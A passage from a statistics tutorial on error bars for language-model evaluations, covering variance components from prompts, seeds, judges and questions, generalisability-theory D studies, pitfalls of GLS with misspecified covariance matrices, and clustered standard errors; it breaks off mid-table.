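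With a single run for each combination, the interaction between sources can't be separated from the remaining noise. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, has 14,400 scores, one for each combination of 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring methods, so it can't distinguish the four-way interaction from pure error. In the example of prompts and seeds, σᵣ² also combines the interaction with noise. The standard error of the 20-run average is unaffected, since both parts are divided by 20. But the size of each part matters when deciding whether to run each combination again, because repetition reduces only the noise.

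Repeated runs can also fail to measure noise if the server returns saved responses, a risk that Zhou and colleagues raised. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had language models grade the same answers three times each. At first, a server cache returned an identical stored response for 99.8% of the repeats, so the noise component appeared to be zero. Anand discovered the caching from the response identifiers.

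The same limit applies to individual questions. From one wrong answer, an evaluator can't tell whether the system never solves that question or was unlucky on that attempt. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each. If the five runs of a task always agree, one run per task gives the exact average of all 4,400 outcomes. But the evaluator can't know that they agree after seeing only one, so a valid interval has to allow for the other runs differing. Cheng and colleagues prove that, for some perfectly consistent systems, the average width of such an interval can't fall below about 0.29/√M when the number of tasks M is large. With 880 tasks, that is roughly 1 percentage point.

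One solution is to run every task once and a random quarter of the tasks twice, for a total of 1,100 runs. If the paired runs rarely disagree, the interval can be narrower. On recorded results from the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, this method gave narrower intervals for 15 of 16 model configurations than 1,100 runs chosen at random, with a median reduction of 31%. The method assumes nothing about how the outcomes arose, but it applies only to the fixed set of tasks.

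### Adding the choice of questions

The standard error of 1.05 in the example applies to the benchmark's own 500 questions. For generalised accuracy, the evaluator has to add the variance due to question sampling. As before, let B be the part of a mark's variance that comes from the question and W the part that comes from the answer. With n independent runs under the same conditions, Zhou and colleagues estimate B and W as follows.

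- For each question, compute the share of correct answers, p̂ᵢ. The average of p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) × n/(n − 1) over the questions estimates W.
- The sample variance of the p̂ᵢ contains both real differences between questions and leftover answer noise. Subtracting W/n leaves an estimate of B.

Both steps need at least two runs. If B is three quarters of a mark's total variance of 0.21, as in the earlier example of a 70% score, then B/N = 0.1575/500, or 3.15 squared percentage points. Adding this to every entry of V raises the variance of the average from 1.10 to 4.25 and the standard error from 1.05 to 2.06. With unlimited prompts and seeds, the standard error would still be √3.15 = 1.77, and only more questions could reduce it further.

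Repeat runs can help more on one test than on another with the same average score. NIST fitted mixed models to right-or-wrong answers on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. A group of AI models scored about 83% on each. One task involves reading simple tables of data, and the other involves judging whether arguments are logically valid. The AI models answered each table question more consistently across attempts, but their performance varied more between table questions. The same number of repeat runs would therefore help less on the table task, where new questions would be more useful.

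### Planning further runs

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced *generalisability theory* in 1963 to study the reliability of tests and examiners. Its first step, a *G study*, estimates the variance components from a pilot. Its second, a *D study* (D for "decision"), puts those components into the variance formula with different numbers of prompts, seeds, graders or questions to predict the standard error of evaluations not yet run.

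The D study gives the following results for the example with fixed questions. The last column is half the width of a typical 95% interval, including the t multiplier.

| Design | Runs | Standard error | Multiplier | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 prompts × 5 seeds | 20 | 1.05 | 3.0 | ±3.2 |
| 4 prompts × 50 seeds | 200 | 1.00 | 3.2 | ±3.2 |
| 8 prompts × 5 seeds | 40 | 0.76 | 2.3 | ±1.7 |
| 20 prompts, each with its own seed | 20 | 0.51 | 2.1 | ±1.1 |

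Using ten times as many seeds leaves the interval unchanged. Doubling the number of prompts nearly halves it, because the standard error and the multiplier both fall. The last design has only 20 runs and the shortest interval. Its runs share neither prompts nor seeds, so the naive formula is correct for them. But this design can't show how much of the variance comes from prompts, which an evaluator needs to know when planning the next evaluation. It also requires twenty prompts that are all reasonable ways of asking the questions.

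The best design depends on which result the evaluator reports. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained two kinds of small agent to find an object in a grid world, with 30 training seeds for each kind, then tested each trained agent on 64 maps and repeated the tests three times. About ten training seeds per kind would be enough to detect a 10-point difference in final success rates. A yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task would need about a hundred, because 76% of the verdict's variance between seeds came from randomness in the tests. The study's variance formula has a separate term for maps, which plays the same role as B/N and applies only to claims about new maps.

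#### Graders and prompts in Messing's study

In 2026, Messing applied a D study to language-model evaluations, using REML in the program that Bates and colleagues describe. One application was to AILuminate, a benchmark on which judges decide whether a model's response is safe. Three language models judged 141 responses from four models, under five wordings of the judging prompt and with eight repetitions. A second application used 200 questions from MMLU, which has an answer key and so needs no judge. Three models answered them under four prompts and three temperatures, again with eight repetitions. The table shows what share of the average score's variance came from each source.

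| Source | AILuminate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Responses or questions, within categories | 20.8% | 72.2% |
| Differences between categories | Under 5% | 7.7% |
| Judges (AILuminate) or tested models (MMLU) | 43.8% | 6.7% |
| Interaction of the judge or model with the item | 16.7% | 10.5% |
| Prompt wording, including interactions | 12.4%, nearly all with the judge | 2.7% |

On AILuminate, the judges and their interactions account for 73% of the variance, so averaging over more judges helps most, while repeating the same judgement barely helps. On MMLU, adding new questions helps most. The variance due to the tested models isn't error if the evaluator wants the score of one particular model.

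In the safety application and another on political ideology, naive standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. Messing also examined coverage using language models in place of the voters on Chatbot Arena. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With a single judge and prompt, the naive 95% interval's coverage fell to 78% at 2,000 matches, while the corrected interval's coverage stayed at 95% or above. The corrected interval was sometimes wider than this target required, because it also allowed for judges and prompts outside the study.

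The D study for AILuminate started from the cheapest design, with one judge, one prompt and no repetition.

| Change | Cost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer responses, more judges | Same | 9% lower |
| 3 judges and 3 prompts | 9 times | 49% lower |
| 3 judges, 5 prompts and 8 repetitions | 120 times | Only about 5% lower again |

Messing used simulated evaluations on MMLU to compare ways of allocating the same budget. Asking each question three times with one prompt gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design guided by the variance components. Asking each question once worked well until the questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The guided design included new prompts from that point, and at larger budgets its error was about half that of asking each question once.

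These percentages depend on the choice of judges and prompts. Three judges provide only two degrees of freedom, so the judge component is uncertain, and an interval based on it should use a larger multiplier than Messing's 1.96. Leaving out any one judge changed the total share of the judge terms to between 68% and 83%, which at least suggests that these terms dominate whichever three judges are chosen. The choice of prompts matters even more. Messing excluded a fifth MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter answer, because many responses to it were cut off. If those responses had counted as wrong, the prompt terms would have made up 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%. An evaluator therefore has to decide which prompts are reasonable before the prompt component can be interpreted.

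Messing did a related calculation for Terminal-Bench 2.0, treating the *harness*, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools, as part of the prompt. The leaderboard's intervals include only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models they don't overlap. When Messing added the variance from tasks and harnesses, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

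#### How much repetition can achieve

For generalised accuracy with a single prompt, the variance of the score is (B + W/n)/N, so repetition can reduce it by at most a factor of

1 + W/B

This is the earlier limit of 1/ρ on the effective number of runs, since ρ = B/(B + W). Zhou and colleagues estimated this limit for the models in their programming study. The median was 1.34, so even unlimited repetition would shorten the median model's interval by only 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. The limit ranged from 1.05 (a 2% reduction) to 1.71 (a 23% reduction). After five runs, answer sampling made up only 6% of the remaining variance for the median model. The median limit was similar, at 1.29, with a shorter prompt.

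The limit would probably be higher at a higher temperature or on a benchmark with more questions of medium difficulty, because repeated answers would differ more often. There is no such limit for benchmark accuracy.

If new questions cost nothing to write, the evaluator should ask as many as possible and run each once. But a good question can be expensive. Let c_q be the cost of a new question and c_a the cost of one answer, so that N questions with n runs cost N(c_q + nc_a). For a fixed budget, the variance is proportional to

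(B + W/n)(c_q + nc_a) = Bc_q + Wc_a + nBc_a + Wc_q/n

Only the last two terms depend on n. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the optimal number of runs:

n = √(Wc_q/(Bc_a))

In Zhou and colleagues' data, W/B was about 0.28. At that ratio, repeating questions is worthwhile once a question costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer, and five runs are optimal when it costs about 88 times as much. The exact number of runs isn't critical. If questions cost ten times more than that, the optimum would be about 16 runs, but using five would make the interval only 1.3% wider than necessary. If they cost a tenth as much, five runs would be too many and would make the interval 9% wider than necessary.

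On this benchmark, the better reason for a second or third run is to estimate W and B at all. Zhou and colleagues tested how well a small pilot does this by using two or three runs on half the problems to predict the limit for the other half. The average error was 0.18 to 0.27, which is large compared with a typical W/B of 0.34, so the pilot gives only a rough idea of how much repetition can help.

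#### When adding questions stops helping

Zhou and colleagues' programs either passed or failed the tests, so the study had no judge component. Anand studied benchmarks on which a language model scores each answer, and found that questions can reach a limit too. Most of the 350,000 judgements in Anand's study come from nine judges scoring 42 systems from 0 to 5. The systems answered questions from three benchmarks of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand selected for its ability to separate systems.

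Anand's aim was to tell systems apart, which changes the relevant components. A judge who is equally lenient with every system doesn't affect the differences between them, so the judge's own variance drops out. What remains is the interaction of system and judge: some judges favour some systems. With n_q questions, n_j judges and n_r repetitions, the error variance of a system's score is

σ²(system × question)/n_q + σ²(system × judge)/n_j + σ²(all three)/(n_q n_j) + σ²(noise)/(n_q n_j n_r)

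The second term doesn't contain n_q, so with one judge it stays the same however many questions the evaluator adds. Anand measures the effect with a reliability coefficient, the variance of the systems' true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. With one judge and unlimited questions from MT-Bench, the coefficient was at most 0.60, below the conventional standard of 0.8. The panel of nine judges included a deliberately weak one and an outdated one. With the six current judges, the maximum was 0.798 on MT-Bench and above 0.8 on the other three sets.

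Anand recommends spending money on judges before questions. With 30 MT-Bench questions, reaching 0.8 would take 25 judges from the panel of nine, or five from the panel of six. But the first figure is so high partly because there are so few questions. The maximum for one judge is 0.60, so the system-by-judge variance is two thirds of the variance between systems. With unlimited questions, three judges would therefore be enough, since 1/(1 + 0.67/3) = 0.82. A small benchmark with one judge needs both more questions and more judges.

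Changing how the judges score can help more than adding judges or questions. On the same MT-Bench material, replacing Anand's general-purpose scoring guide with the benchmark's own instructions, 10-point scale and reference answers reduced the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. In a smaller test with 11 systems, the judges compared two answers instead of scoring one, and agreed so well on which systems were better that a single judge was enough (maximum coefficient 0.986). However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. More judges or questions wouldn't remove this bias, but showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results does.

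## What goes wrong when the covariance matrix is inaccurate?

Generalised least squares gives the best weights only if the evaluator supplies the correct covariance matrix. If the matrix is wrong, the estimate can fall outside the range of the scores or be less precise than a simpler average, and its error bar can be far too short. The danger is greatest when the matrix contains high correlations, when it depends on the scores themselves, or when the evaluator estimates many of its entries from little data.

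### Negative weights

Suppose run 1 scores 70 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and run 2 scores 74 with a standard deviation of 2. The evaluator believes that their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which makes the covariance c = 0.8 × 1 × 2 = 1.6. With two runs, the GLS weight of run 2 is

(σ₁² − c)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2c) = (1 − 1.6)/(1 + 4 − 3.2) = −0.33

Run 1 gets the remaining 1.33. The combined score is 68.7, below both runs, with a standard error of 0.89.

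A combined estimate below both scores can be correct. At a correlation of 0.8, an error of 1 point in run 1 goes with an average error of 1.6 points in run 2, so run 2's higher score is evidence that both scores are too high. Nisius (2014), in *On the combination of correlated estimates of a physics observable*, shows that the less precise measurement gets a negative weight whenever the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger, which is 0.5 here. Forcing the estimate to lie between the two scores would be a mistake, because the true value usually lies outside the range of two strongly correlated measurements. When Nisius simulated pairs with a correlation of 0.9 and standard deviations of 0.85 and 1.15, the true value lay between the two measurements in only 14% of pairs.

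For two evaluation runs, a correlation high enough to make one weight negative requires a shared error that affects one run more than the other. A lenient grader might cause this if run 2 contains long answers that leave more room for judgement. If a shared effect moves both scores equally, as in the additive model used so far, the covariance is the variance of that effect. It can't exceed the variance of either run, so neither weight can be negative. A negative weight for one of two runs is therefore a good reason to check the matrix. Larger unbalanced designs can produce negative weights even under the additive model.

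The next table shows how much the results depend on the assumed correlation. The last column gives the actual standard error if the true correlation is 0.3.

| Assumed correlation | Weights | Combined score | Claimed standard error | Real standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80, 0.20 | 70.8 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.89, 0.11 | 70.4 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 1.00, 0.00 | 70.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
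| 0.8 | 1.33, −0.33 | 68.7 | 0.89 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 1.57, −0.57 | 67.7 | 0.74 | 1.64 |

An evaluator who assumes a correlation of 0.8 reports a standard error of 0.89 when the real one is 1.30. Ignoring the correlation and weighting by inverse variance, as in the first row, would give a real standard error of 1.00.

The claimed standard error peaks at a correlation of 0.5 and then falls, reaching zero at a correlation of 1. *Regression with Strongly Correlated Data* describes the same pattern in fits to simulated magnetic measurements of a plasma. Valassi and Chierici prove that when any weight is negative, raising some of the correlations always lowers the claimed standard error, as it does here above 0.5. Assuming that a shared error is fully correlated therefore makes the estimate look more precise in these cases, although the assumption may seem cautious.

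The gap between the two scores partly tests the assumed correlation. If the correlation is 0.8, the difference between the runs has a variance of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A gap of at least 4 points, or 3.0 standard deviations, would then happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. If the correlation is 0.3, it would happen about 4% of the time. Nisius recommends this test before combining results, but notes that a single pair can't show whether a large gap is due to chance or a wrong matrix.

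### Leaving out a source of error

Weights can also be poor when the matrix has no correlations. Suppose one run uses 100 questions and another uses 1,000 different questions. The runs use different prompts, and both score near 70%. Sampling questions and answers gives the runs variances of 21 and 2.1 squared percentage points. Weighting by the inverse of these variances gives the larger run 91% of the weight and a claimed standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

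If differences between prompts also shift scores with a standard deviation of 5 points, they add 25 squared points of variance to each run. The real standard error of this weighted average is then 4.8 points, worse than the plain average's 4.3. The correct GLS weights, 0.37 and 0.63, would give 4.1. Lewis and Linzer (2005) studied this mistake in regressions whose outcomes are estimates, and concluded that standard weighting by sampling error typically does more harm than good. In their simulations, feasible GLS, which also estimates the missing variance, gave appreciable gains when sampling error was a large share of the total variance and varied greatly between observations.

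### Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle

A well-known puzzle from nuclear data arises when the covariance matrix is computed from the measurements themselves. Two measurements of one quantity are 1.5 and 1.0. Each has an independent error of 10%, and they share an error of 20%. The usual calculation converts these percentages into absolute errors.

| Measurement | Independent error | Common error | Total variance |
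|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.1125 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.0500 |

The covariance is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. GLS then gives the measurements weights of −0.24 and 1.24, so the combined estimate is 0.88, which is below both measurements. The physicist Robert Peelle described the problem in a 1987 memorandum, and it became known as Peelle's Pertinent Puzzle.

The matrix is inaccurate because its entries are based on a common error of 0.30 for one measurement and 0.20 for the other. Both measurements estimate the same quantity, so a common error of 20% has the same absolute size in each, 20% of the true value. The two figures differ only because one measurement came out high and the other low. If we calculate every entry from one common value instead, the variances are equal, the weights are 0.5 each, and the result is 1.25.

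Dorigo (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Ordering*, gives a formula for the distortion when the independent errors have fixed sizes and the common error is a fraction s of the value:

estimate = m/(1 + s²H)

Here m is the average weighted by the independent errors, and H measures how much the measurements disagree. For two measurements, H is the squared difference divided by the sum of their independent variances. For measurements of 10 and 11, each with an independent error of 0.5 and a common error of 20%, m is 10.5 and H is 1/0.5 = 2, so the estimate is 10.5/1.08 = 9.72. Under the correct model, H contains no information about the true value, yet any disagreement lowers this estimate. Dorigo distinguishes this effect from negative weights under a fixed matrix, which can be legitimate.

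The puzzle has affected analyses in astronomy. *Bias-free model fitting of correlated data in interferometry* (2021) shows that a shared calibration factor can pull the fitted brightness contrast below every measurement. *Towards reliable uncertainties in IR interferometry* (2019) reports a fit that fell far from the data for this reason. The 2019 paper's remedy was to calculate the covariance matrix from fitted values rather than measured ones.

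Nisius argues that the original numbers make the danger look larger than it is. Measurements as far apart as 1.0 and 1.5 would occur only 1.5% of the time under the stated errors, so combining them by any method is questionable. If the higher measurement is 1.25 with its absolute errors unchanged, the two treatments give 0.94 and 1.02, a small difference compared with the standard error of about 0.22. For a combination of top-quark mass measurements, they give 173.21 and 173.26 GeV.

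Evaluation runs have the same problem if the evaluator estimates each run's variance as p(1 − p)/N from that run's own score. Suppose a system scores 92% and 96% in two runs on the same 100 questions, and the errors in these scores as estimates of generalised accuracy have a correlation of 0.75. The formula gives standard deviations of 2.71 and 1.96 points. Their ratio is 0.72, just below the correlation, so the lower score gets a slightly negative weight and the combined score is 96.2%.

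But the true variance is the same for both runs, because the system, the settings and the number of questions are the same. If the formula uses the average score of 94% for both runs, the weights are equal and the estimate is 94%. The standard error rises from 2.0 to 2.2 points.

Because p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, computing each run's variance from its own score gives more weight to scores further from 50%. This pulls the estimate up when scores are above 50% and down when they are below. A run that scores 100% appears to have no error and gets all the weight. Runs under the same conditions should therefore share one value of p. If conditions differ, such as when only some runs allow a calculator, the evaluator can use the fitted accuracy for each condition.

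### Why feasible GLS is overconfident

Feasible GLS puts an estimated matrix into the variance formula (X'V⁻¹X)⁻¹, which assumes that V is known. This makes the reported variance too small for two reasons. First, it gives too much weight to runs whose variances happen to be underestimated, so the formula underestimates the minimum variance, which ideal weights would achieve. Second, the estimated weights aren't ideal, so the real variance is larger than this minimum.

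Suppose two independent groups of runs estimate the same quantity, and the average of each group has a true variance of 1. Equal weights are then best and give a variance of 0.5. If an evaluator instead estimates the two variances as 0.5 and 1.5, the mean of the estimates is correct, but GLS gives the groups weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The variance calculated from these estimates is 1/(1/0.5 + 1/1.5) = 0.375, while the true variance with those weights is 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

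For normal errors, we can calculate the average of both quantities over all possible variance estimates.

| Runs in each group | Average variance reported | Variance with ideal weights | Real variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.475 | 0.50 | 0.525 |

Freedman and Peters (1984), in *Bootstrapping a Regression Equation*, prove that the three variances always come in this order in a model of this kind, and extend the result to more general linear models. They also measured the problem in a model that the US Department of Energy used to forecast industrial energy demand. The model covered 10 regions and allowed their errors to be correlated, so the analyst had to estimate the 55 distinct entries of the regional covariance matrix, as well as 15 coefficients, from 18 years of data.

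Freedman and Peters used the *bootstrap*, which creates artificial data by resampling the real data:

1. Fit the model by feasible GLS and keep the residuals, the differences between actual and fitted values. Each year has a set of ten, one for each region.
2. Treat the fitted model as the truth. Draw 18 yearly sets of residuals at random, with replacement, and add them to the model's predictions to create an artificial dataset. Keeping each set together preserves the correlation between regions.
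3. Fit the model to the artificial dataset in the same way, including the estimation of the covariance matrix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get 100 sets of estimates. Their spread shows the real standard error in this artificial world, which can be compared with the one that the formula typically reports.

| Coefficient | Real spread | Typical formula value | Typical bootstrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
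| Fuel price | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Previous year's consumption | 0.042 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Manufacturing output | 0.039 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Hot weather | 0.025 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
| Cold weather | 0.052 | 0.019 | 0.043 |

The real spread was 2.5 to 3 times what the formula gave. For the price coefficient, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true value only about 56% of the time if the errors were normal. Re-estimating the matrix from the new residuals and fitting again seemed to improve the coefficients, but it made the standard errors understate the spread even more.

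Beck and Katz (1995), in *What to Do (and Not to Do) with Time-Series Cross-Section Data*, found the same problem in political science, where researchers often compare 10 to 20 countries over a few decades. In their simulations, feasible GLS could understate variability by 50% to 300% in practical situations, meaning the real spread was 1.5 to 4 times the reported one. With N countries and T years, there are about 2T/N observations per estimated covariance, which in many studies was only slightly more than two. Reed and Webb (2011), in *The PCSE Estimator Is Good, Just Not As Good As You Think*, reproduced their main results.

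This count is also useful for evaluation runs. Twenty runs on the same 500 questions give about 2 × 500/20 = 50 observations for each covariance. But if the 20 runs used four prompts, the evaluator still has only four observations of the prompt effect.

Beck and Katz recommend keeping the OLS estimate and correcting only its standard error. Researchers dispute how much precision this loses. *A Monte Carlo Evaluation of the Efficiency of the PCSE Estimator* finds that feasible GLS estimates are usually more precise, often substantially, unless the number of years is close to the number of countries. In *Another Look At What To Do With Time-Series Cross-Section Data*, Chen, Lin and Reed simulated data modelled on US states and found that the corrected OLS standard errors were generally better than those of feasible GLS but also sometimes unreliable. The evidence against feasible GLS is therefore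 stronger for its standard errors than for its estimates.

### Estimating fewer parameters

The simplest remedy is to give V a structure with few unknowns. Beck and Katz question why analysts estimate a separate year-to-year correlation for each country while assuming that all the other coefficients are the same across countries. For evaluation runs, V can be built from the variance components for prompts and seeds. In a balanced design, the weights stay equal, so errors in estimating these components affect only the error bar.

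Yu and colleagues tested an even simpler structure, a single average correlation, on language models that answer each question eight times. They calculated the effective number of independent answers from this average and from the full matrix, which has 28 separate correlations. Across 60 combinations of model and benchmark, the full matrix gave a number that was on average 1.01 times the one from the single correlation, and never more than 1.15 times. Under the earlier formula for the variance of an average, the two numbers are the same when the variances are equal.

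A single correlation is fairly easy to estimate. In a pilot with four answers to each of 50 mathematics questions, the correlation's standard error was at most 14% of its value, compared with about 21% for 25 questions. But a matrix with one variance and one correlation always gives equal weights, so it can correct only the estimate's error bar.

### Shrinking the matrix

*Shrinkage* replaces the estimated matrix with a compromise between it and a simpler one. A common form adds a constant λ to every variance and leaves the covariances unchanged, giving V + λI. This lowers the correlations and moves the weights towards the equal weights of a plain average.

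In the example with scores of 70 and 74, setting λ to 1 raises the variances to 2 and 5. The weights become 0.89 and 0.11, and the combined score is 70.4.

| True correlation | Standard error with original weights | Standard error with shrunk weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.98 |

Shrinkage therefore reduces precision somewhat if the original matrix was right and improves it by more if the correlation was too high. Too much shrinkage is also harmful. A very large λ makes the weights equal, so the noisier run counts for half and the standard error at a correlation of 0.3 is 1.24. The shrunk matrix should be used only for the weights, because putting it into the GLS variance formula gives a standard error of 1.40, which is wrong for both correlations.

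Yu and colleagues proposed weights of this kind in September 2026 for combining several *reasoning paths*, a language model's separate attempts at the same question:

weights = (V + λI)⁻¹g/[g'(V + λI)⁻¹g]

The column g contains the estimated quality of each path. If all the paths are equally good, g is a column of 1s and the formula is ordinary GLS with a shrunk matrix. The method combines embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent text inside the model. It estimates V from a separate set of calibration problems.

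The paper gives no accuracy results for these weights, because its experiments combine final answers by voting. In those experiments, using eight different prompts instead of one lowered the average correlation between attempts in 55 of the 60 combinations, with a mean reduction of 16%. Majority-vote accuracy changed by less than 2 points on average in each of six subject areas. It is still unknown whether shrunk GLS weights would do better. Kohli's mixed results with inverse-correlation weights for AI judges suggest that any gain would need to be checked on new data.

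### Correcting the standard error

An evaluator can also keep the feasible GLS estimate and widen its error bar. In 1997, Michael Kenward and James Roger published the best-known method for doing this in mixed models.

1. Estimate how much the uncertainty in V adds to the variance of the estimate. In the example with five runs per group, this is the gap of 0.10 between the ideal variance of 0.50 and the real variance of 0.60. The formula's average of 0.40 is too low by the same amount. The two gaps are approximately equal in any model where V is a sum of variance components, so the method adds the estimated gap twice.
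2. Replace 1.96 with a multiplier from the t distribution.

In the earlier balanced example with four prompts and five seeds, the first part adds nothing because the weights don't depend on V. The second gives the same multiplier as Satterthwaite's approximation, about 3.0. In unbalanced designs, both parts matter. The correction is an approximation that assumes the structure of V is right, and it works best when the errors in the estimated components are moderate. It can't fix a matrix with 55 free entries estimated from 18 observations.

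The bootstrap is more flexible because it repeats the whole procedure, including the estimation of V. In Freedman and Peters' experiment it removed most of the overconfidence, but its standard errors were still 17% to 26% too small. Residuals are smaller than the true errors because the model has been fitted to the same data, and there is no general rule for how much to enlarge them.

### Recomputing the answer over a range of correlations

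None of these methods helps when the data contain no information about a correlation, for example because every run used the same grader. The evaluator can then calculate the combined score for each plausible correlation. In the table of assumed correlations, values from 0 to 0.5 give scores between 70.0 and 70.8, while 0.8 gives 68.7. The score is stable unless the correlation exceeds 0.5, so the evaluator needs to consider whether anything could affect run 2 more strongly than run 1. If that remains unclear, the evaluator can use run 1 alone, which has a standard error of 1.00 whatever the correlation is.

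Some physicists automate this choice by lowering the correlations until the claimed variance is as large as possible, which in this example also leaves only run 1 in the estimate. Another rule, called "reduced correlations", replaces the covariance from each source of error with the smaller of the two variances from that source. Nisius objects that such rules treat well-known and poorly known correlations alike, and that the second rule can even reduce the standard error, from 1.04 to 0.98 in one example. The objection is weaker for evaluation runs if the shared effect moves both scores equally, because the second rule's covariance is then correct.

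Nisius prefers to vary the correlation for one source of error at a time, over a range based on how the measurements were made. In a combination of top-quark measurements from the Tevatron collider, lowering each source's correlation from its assumed value to zero changed the estimated mass by 0.26 GeV in total, with the individual changes combined as independent errors. This was small compared with the mass's standard error of about 0.87 GeV, so the result was fairly robust. One source alone changed the mass by 0.23 GeV, so its correlation is the one most worth measuring better.

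## Can the error bar be corrected without modelling the whole matrix?

An evaluator can keep the plain average of the runs and correct only its error bar. The usual tool is the *clustered standard error*, which allows any pattern of correlation within a group of related answers and assumes no correlation between groups. It needs no model of the covariance matrix V, but it works well only when there are many groups.

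### Deriving the clustered standard error

Let V now have a row for each of the M answers from all the runs. The true variance of their plain average is the sum of all the entries of V divided by M², so the evaluator needs to estimate only this sum. An answer's residual is its mark minus the average mark, and the product of two answers' residuals is a rough estimate of their covariance. As with the deviations of whole runs, the products for all pairs always sum to zero, so the clustered standard error uses only the products for pairs in the same group and replaces the rest with zeros.

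In the formula for the true variance of OLS, this replaces X'VX with a sum over groups:

clustered variance = (X'X)⁻¹ [Σ X_g'u_g u_g'X_g] (X'X)⁻¹

Here u_g is the column of residuals in group g, and X_g contains the matching rows of X. For a plain average, X'X equals M and X_g'u_g is the sum of the group's residuals, U_g. With G groups, the formula becomes

clustered variance = (U₁² + U₂² + … + U_G²)/M²

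Miller's formula for the same quantity adds the products for different answers in the same group to the naive variance. Any single product is a very poor estimate of a covariance, but the errors largely cancel over many groups.

Suppose a system answers the same five questions in each of four runs and gets 12 of the 20 answers right, for an average of 0.6. A right answer has a residual of 0.4 and a wrong one −0.6. The target is generalised accuracy, so the four answers to each question form a group.

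| Question | Right answers out of 4 | Sum of residuals | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 1 | −1.4 | 1.96 |
| 5 | 0 | −2.4 | 5.76 |

The squares add up to 13.2. Dividing by 20² gives a variance of 0.033 and a standard error of 18 percentage points. The naive formula gives √(0.24/20), or 11 points.

Even 18 points is too small, because the residuals are distances from an average fitted to the same marks. Stata, a widely used statistics program, multiplies the variance by about G/(G − 1) to allow for this. Here the factor is 5/4, which raises the standard error to 20 points. When the groups are equal in size, the evaluator can get the same result by averaging the marks for each question and treating the five averages as independent observations. Miller recommends this calculation for repeated runs.

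For benchmark accuracy, differences in difficulty aren't error, so the evaluator should instead group the answers by whatever else they share, such as a prompt.

### When a mixed model gives the same error bar

A mixed model with one random effect per group often leads to the same standard error. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, shows why. If the group effects have variance τ², any two answers in the same group have a covariance of τ². A group of n_g answers contributes n_g(n_g − 1) such entries to V, so together the groups add

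Σ n_g(n_g − 1)τ²/M²

to the variance of the average. The products in the clustered formula have the same expected total, apart from the small bias just described, provided that τ² really is the same for every pair in every group.

In the five-question example, the mean square is 0.825 between questions and 0.1 within them. The question component is therefore (0.825 − 0.1)/4 = 0.181. The variance of the average is 0.181/5 + 0.1/20 = 0.041, which again gives a standard error of 20 points.

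The clustered formula and the mixed model can disagree when some groups have stronger correlations than others. Suppose half the passages in a reading test have 12 questions, with a covariance of 0.10 between marks, and the other half have 4 questions, with a covariance of 0.02. For one passage of each size, the covariances add up to 12 × 11 × 0.10 + 4 × 3 × 0.02 = 13.4. A mixed model estimates a single covariance for all passages. If that estimate is 0.06, the total is (132 + 12) × 0.06 = 8.6, about a third too low. The clustered formula doesn't have this problem, so Mandujano Reyes suggests comparing the two results as a check on the model. Unequal group sizes also affect the estimate itself, because the mixed model's GLS weights are smaller for each answer in a large group.

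A mixed model can also fail to detect correlation within groups. When Mandujano Reyes fitted one to simulated right-or-wrong marks with weak correlations, the software sometimes estimated every variance component as zero. The clustered formula doesn't fit variance components. In simulations with 250 groups, its standard errors averaged 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on group size and correlation strength.

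### Runs that share both prompts and questions

Suppose an evaluator asks 500 questions once under each of 20 prompts and wants a result that applies to new questions and new prompts. Grouping by question leaves out the covariance due to prompts, and vice versa. No single grouping works, because every question appears with every prompt.

Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, solve this by using the product of residuals for every pair of answers that share a prompt, a question or both. They published the method in a journal in 2011. The evaluator calculates three clustered variances and combines them:

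two-way variance = variance by prompt + variance by question − variance by prompt and question together

The subtraction is necessary because the first two terms each include the pairs that share both a prompt and a question. With one answer per combination, the only such pairs are each answer paired with itself.

Suppose the system's accuracy is 70%, so each mark has a total variance of 0.21. Questions contribute 0.1575 of this, prompts contribute 0.0025 (a standard deviation of 5 points) and everything else contributes 0.05. The table shows the typical standard error from each method, in percentage points.

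| Grouping | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.46 |
| By prompt | 1.14 |
| By question | 1.79 |
| Two-way | 2.07 |
| **True value** | **2.11** |

The formula works for any two overlapping groupings. The earlier example had four prompts and five seeds, giving 20 run scores with an average of 70. The formula's three terms for this example are as follows.

| Grouping | Sum of squared group totals | Divided by 20² | After the factor G/(G − 1) |
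|---|---|---|---|
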